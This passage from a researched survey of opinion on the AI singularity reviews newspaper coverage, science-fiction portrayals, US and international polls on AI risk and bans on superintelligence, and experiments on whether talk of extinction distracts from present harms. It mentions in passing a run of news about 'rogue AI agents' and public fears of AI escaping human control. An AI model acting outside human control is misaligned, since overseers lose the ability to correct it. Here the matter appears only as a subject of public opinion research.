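Vinge's version is the hardest to check, because it depends on whether people can still foresee what comes next. The recent forecasts of AI's progress have a mixed record. In December Altman said he could make no confident prediction about 2029. An economist in 1929 could not have predicted 1932 either, so being unable to predict three years ahead is not enough to show that the old models of the world have failed. If forecasts that used to be reliable, such as those for population or electricity use, began to fail together, that would be better evidence.

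Bostrom doubts that anyone would notice the singularity beginning. In a remark quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he compares it to falling past the event horizon of a black hole, after which "everything still seems the same as before". If he is right, the fact that life seems normal is not evidence either way about whether the singularity has begun, and people have no reason to believe a claim that fits any observation.

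People can judge Hassabis's "foothills" claim only once they see what follows. If progress levels off in the next few years, 2026 will look like the year AI transformed mathematics and programming, which would still be remarkable. Altman's "eve" claim is easier to judge because he named some of the inventions he expected and said the next generation of models would start to deliver such inventions.

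## What the public thinks and what singularity talk does to it

Most people have never read Vinge or Good. They hear about AI's future from newspapers, films and social media, and may not believe what they hear. Polls can measure their beliefs, but only experiments can show whether the talk changes anyone's mind.

### Thirty years of newspaper coverage

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) examined how *The New York Times* had covered AI since January 1986. (Horvitz had chaired the 2009 AAAI panel, which wanted to reassure the public.) Fast and Horvitz searched more than three million articles for paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", found about 8,000, and paid three online workers to rate each one for relevance to AI and for optimism. The workers also ticked any of eight hopes and seven concerns that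 the paragraph expressed. The singularity was on both lists, as a hope for benefits such as immortality and as a fear that machines would replace or kill people.

Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years. Coverage of AI rose sharply in late 2009, after advances in neural networks and a front-page story about the panel's meeting at Asilomar. In recent years, the share of AI articles that mentioned a loss of control was more than three times its level in the 1980s. Fast and Horvitz quote a paragraph from the Asilomar story as an example, so the panel's attempt at reassurance added to the number of articles mentioning a loss of control. Fast and Horvitz describe no clear trend in hopes or fears about the singularity.

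The tripling is based on only 231 mentions of lost control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year, and a mention counted even if only one worker marked it. When Fast and Horvitz checked another concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs marked by at least one worker did not express it. Requiring two workers to agree would have removed these mistakes but missed about two in five of the genuine cases. A program trained on the newspaper paragraphs found a similar rise in loss-of-control worries on the discussion site Reddit between 2010 and 2015. This makes the recent part of the trend more believable but provides no evidence about the 1980s.

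A fear can also become more common in public discussion without anyone becoming more afraid. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3.8 million tweets that 1.6 million people in 117 countries posted in the two months after ChatGPT's launch. The tone became more critical, mainly because sceptical people joined the conversation later, while the early enthusiasts mostly kept their views. People with programming and mathematical jobs tended to join early and approve, while people who wrote for a living tended to join later and have more doubts.

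If 70 per cent of a product's first 1,000 users like it, and 40 per cent of the next 1,000 do, approval falls from 70 to 55 per cent although nobody has changed their mind. The tweets were about a chatbot, not the singularity, but the opinions reported in a newspaper could shift in the same way if it started quoting different people.

### The robot uprising

Films made a robot uprising the popular meaning of "singularity". In *The Terminator*, a computer system called Skynet sends robots to hunt people down. In *The Matrix*, machines farm human bodies for electricity, though Eden objected that potatoes would be cheaper to farm. Eden compared the films' plots to the legend of the golem, an artificial servant that breaks free of human control.

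Eden argued that people confuse indifferent machines with hostile ones because they habitually expect machines to acquire human traits for no reason. The confusion can make people less worried as well as more. Someone who thinks a dangerous machine would have to hate people can dismiss the danger by pointing out that computers do not hate anyone, but that does not answer the argument that an indifferent machine could be dangerous.

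Fast and Horvitz's category for loss of control does not separate the two ideas either. Its examples include both Skynet and the film *Ex Machina*, although Eden counts *Ex Machina* among the subtler and more rational portrayals. It is therefore impossible to tell from the rise in such worries which kind of machine the newspaper's readers were hearing about.

Science fiction as a whole is more varied than its most famous films. For *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) worked with critics and a writer from Japan's science-fiction writers' association to choose 115 fictional AI systems. They used statistical analysis to sort these into human-like characters, intelligent machines, helpers such as vehicles, and infrastructure. But the team chose the systems partly for their variety, so the study does not show how often audiences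 meet each kind, and a single popular film such as *The Terminator* may have influenced more people than dozens of novels about helpful machines.

Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* also complained that Hollywood's stories had crowded out an accurate picture of what AI could do. One, from the arts and humanities, extended the complaint to serious books, saying that Bostrom and Tegmark told such wonderful stories about AGI that it was very easy to talk about, even though it was not necessarily the greatest risk.

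### What Americans believe

American opinion is now much gloomier than the newspaper coverage was. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys from 2026, all with random samples, and found more negative than positive views of AI in every one. Roser excluded polls that anyone can sign up for because they may be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but only 3 per cent did when the Pew Research Center put the question to a random sample.

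Two more polls date from September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports one by AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with a research institute at the University of Chicago. The other is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its sample size comes from a Turkish news report, Anadolu Agency's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*. The table shows these two polls alongside three of Roser's five.

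| Poll (2026) | Adults | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, 19–23 March | 1,397 | AI's effect on daily life | 55% more harm than good, 34% more good than harm |
| Pew, 22–28 June | 3,488 | Feelings about AI in daily life | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 | Pace of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
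| Quinnipiac, released 30 September | 1,202 | AI as a threat to human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat, 25% not so or not at all |
| Ipsos, 9–13 October | 2,545 | AI's effect on society | 17% extremely bad, 2% extremely good |

The number of optimists depends heavily on how the question is worded. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37 per cent of people took it and only 9 per cent gave a positive answer. Quinnipiac made people choose between harm and good, and 34 per cent chose good. The ratio of concerned to excited people in Pew's surveys has also risen, from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one now. Pew's 2021 question included a short definition that mentioned recognising speech and pictures, which may have made AI sound less threatening, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a change.

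The worry crosses party lines. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) wrote in their news story on the poll, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, that the risk of AI escaping control was "once the stuff of science fiction" but had become a more pressing concern.

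Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Roser concluded from the answers that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That is probably true, but the 73 per cent figure is weak evidence of how large they think the risk is. Someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a hundred could reasonably be somewhat concerned, and so could the AI researchers whose median estimate in 2023 was 5 per cent. The words "could potentially" also make it easier to express concern. The 38 per cent who were very concerned are better evidence of real alarm.

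Other polls have asked about the same danger. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a September poll in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list last updated in January 2024, includes an earlier poll in which 44 per cent were worried about an existential threat and 55 per cent were not. The rise is in the same direction as Pew's, but the polls' wording differs too much to measure it exactly.

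When Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own. So more of them share Joy's fear of misuse than Yudkowsky's fear of the machines themselves. Most also distrusted the industry's leaders, with 74 per cent having little or no trust in the people who run AI companies.

Quinnipiac's September poll followed a run of news about rogue AI agents, which may have raised the figures. But people answered its question about harm and good in everyday life almost the same way as in March, so the news had not changed their general view of AI much.

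### Slowing, stopping and banning

None of these questions mentions superintelligence or the singularity. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, commissioned a survey that did ask about superhuman AI. Of the 2,000 American adults surveyed between 29 September and 5 October 2025, 64 per cent thought nobody should develop it until it was proven safe, and only 5 per cent supported the fast, unregulated development they saw around them (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

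The 64 per cent is made up of two groups. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30 per cent of adults thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and 34 per cent would accept it once it had been shown to be safe and controllable. (The article discloses that the Institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher.) The second group's view is close to the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Institute released at about the same time, while the first group's view goes further than the statement.

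In a longer analysis of the survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025) adds that few people expected expert-level AI to lead quickly to superhuman AI. So most of those who wanted to delay superhuman AI did not share Good's view that an intelligence explosion would follow. They may have been thinking of jobs, misuse or the companies' motives. Campaigners can fairly cite the 64 per cent as support for caution, but not for the idea of an intelligence explosion.

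Support for stopping depends heavily on the alternatives on offer:

- In September 2026 Quinnipiac gave people four options, and 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent chose to slow down.
- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.
- Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that more than two-thirds of voters agreed with a proposal in Congress to pause AI development until there were guardrails and to ban superintelligence completely.
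- In October, Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

These results are compatible. A person who would choose a slowdown from a list may still agree with a pause when a slowdown isn't an option. The proposal in Congress also combined a ban with guardrails, so someone who cared only about the guardrails might have accepted both. Americans want more caution than they are getting, but the polls do not show that a majority would choose a ban over strict rules.

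One poll did use the word "singularity". In September 2025 the science website Live Science asked its readers whether people should let AI reach that point. 1,787 readers had replied when the site reported the results in *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'*. Of these, 46 per cent wanted to stop AI development immediately, 30 per cent wanted to delay it until there were proper safeguards, and 9 per cent thought the benefits would outweigh the risks.

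Readers chose whether to answer, so these figures are not reliable evidence of public opinion. The article also defined the singularity as the arrival of a superintelligence that could improve itself and escape human control, and few people would welcome a machine described like that. A pollster could test the effect of the word itself by giving everyone the same description, calling it "the singularity" for half of them and "superintelligence" for the rest, and comparing the answers.

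### Differences between countries

The American mood on AI is unusual. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries. In all five of Roser's American surveys, negative feelings outweighed positive ones.

Familiarity with AI does not seem to make people less nervous about it. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to worry more about the future, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West". Heavy use and worry are compatible, since a person can find a chatbot useful today and still worry about what its successors will do in ten years. People in rich countries may also have more to lose from upheaval, or may hear more warnings. A comparison of national averages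 cannot separate these explanations.

Views of AI differed between countries before chatbots became common. Kelley, Moessner and colleagues (2020) surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries on six continents for *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, and found that the four reactions in the title were more common in some countries than in others. Rauchfleisch and colleagues found that, on Twitter, people from more individualistic countries joined the discussion of ChatGPT earlier but were more negative about it. Fewer of the users were positive in countries where people are less comfortable with uncertainty.

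In Japan, AI researchers and science-fiction writers have unusually close ties. Osawa and colleagues report that the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence and several engineering societies have regularly published special articles on science fiction. The novelist Satoshi Hase, a co-author of the study, has taken part in the Society's ethics committee and helped write ethical standards. Masahiko Inami, a virtual-reality researcher, has said that the camouflage in *Ghost in the Shell* influenced his work on making objects look transparent.

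Osawa and colleagues emphasise the hopeful side of Vinge's idea. They describe the singularity as intelligence extending itself, with no fundamental distinction between human and machine. They are more critical of Kurzweil's use of the term, citing the French computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia's complaint that Kurzweil's abuse of it had led to hype. The idea also has a very rich Japanese supporter, Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank. He said in 2017 that he was in a hurry to raise and invest money because the singularity was approaching. But the views of researchers and an investor don't show what most Japanese people think.

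### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". As Price notes, it concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Gebru and O'Sullivan have made similar complaints, and so has Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute.

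Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, put the complaint into the form of an argument with two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions and argue for regulating themselves, lets companies turn public debate towards future risks, and leads politicians to concentrate on future systems.
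2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms that AI is causing now.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so Swoboda and colleagues questioned the premises. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that talk of extinction was the cause. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the talk. They also pointed out that more investment could pay for work on present problems as well as future ones. Executives signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but so did academics and people from charities who did not share the executives' interests.

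Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which warns about extinction, so he has a stake in the answer. The objections are still sound, but they show only that the claim is unproven, not that it is false.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the part of the claim that concerns ordinary readers. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced the samples by gender and political views, and nobody took part twice.

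One group of participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential threats from AI, another read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a fourth read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely this was within ten years, or how serious the impact would be. In the last experiment they rated all three.

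If headlines about extinction distracted readers from immediate harms, they should have lowered readers' ratings of those harms. The table gives the main effects of those headlines. The adjusted *p* is roughly the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests.

| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
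|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

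The headlines made people take existential dangers somewhat more seriously, and on most measures they did not make immediate harms seem smaller. In the June experiment, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read. Hoes and Gilardi concluded that people keep worrying about present harms even when they are warned of catastrophe.

The fall of 0.42 in May is the best evidence for distraction. It narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold, but it did not reappear in June, when the experiment was larger. Hoes and Gilardi had also registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, three or four of the 69 tests would be expected to pass an unadjusted 0.05 threshold, so a single odd result is not surprising. On the other hand, five headlines are very little exposure compared with years of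 news, and everyone in the group without headlines had presumably heard both kinds of warning already.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, concluded from the experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich statement that discussing long-term risks did not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

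Her caution is justified, because the experiments measured only what individuals thought. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they leave open what happens to research funding, regulators' attention and institutional agendas. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

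A survey participant can become more worried about everything at once, but a legislature has a limited number of days for hearings, and a newspaper has one front page. If a foundation gives three of its ten AI grants to research on extinction, it has seven left for everything else unless it finds more money. Legislators, funders and editors could therefore neglect present harms even if no reader of the headlines did. They might instead give present harms more attention if alarm about extinction persuaded them to spend more time and money on AI in general.

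Talk of extinction may also be a poor way for campaigners to get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that concern rises when the message is about lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health. They thought that people struggled to connect extinction with their own lives, and that campaigns built around it had not led to lasting public action.

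In Fast and Horvitz's newspaper data, worries about losing control of AI, machines without ethics and lost jobs all became more common in the same period, which is weak evidence that the first did not crowd out the others. But their list of concerns had no category for biased algorithms or invasions of privacy, the harms that critics most often say the press neglects. A researcher could check whether stories on those subjects made up a smaller share of all AI coverage after the extinction statement of May 2023 than before it.
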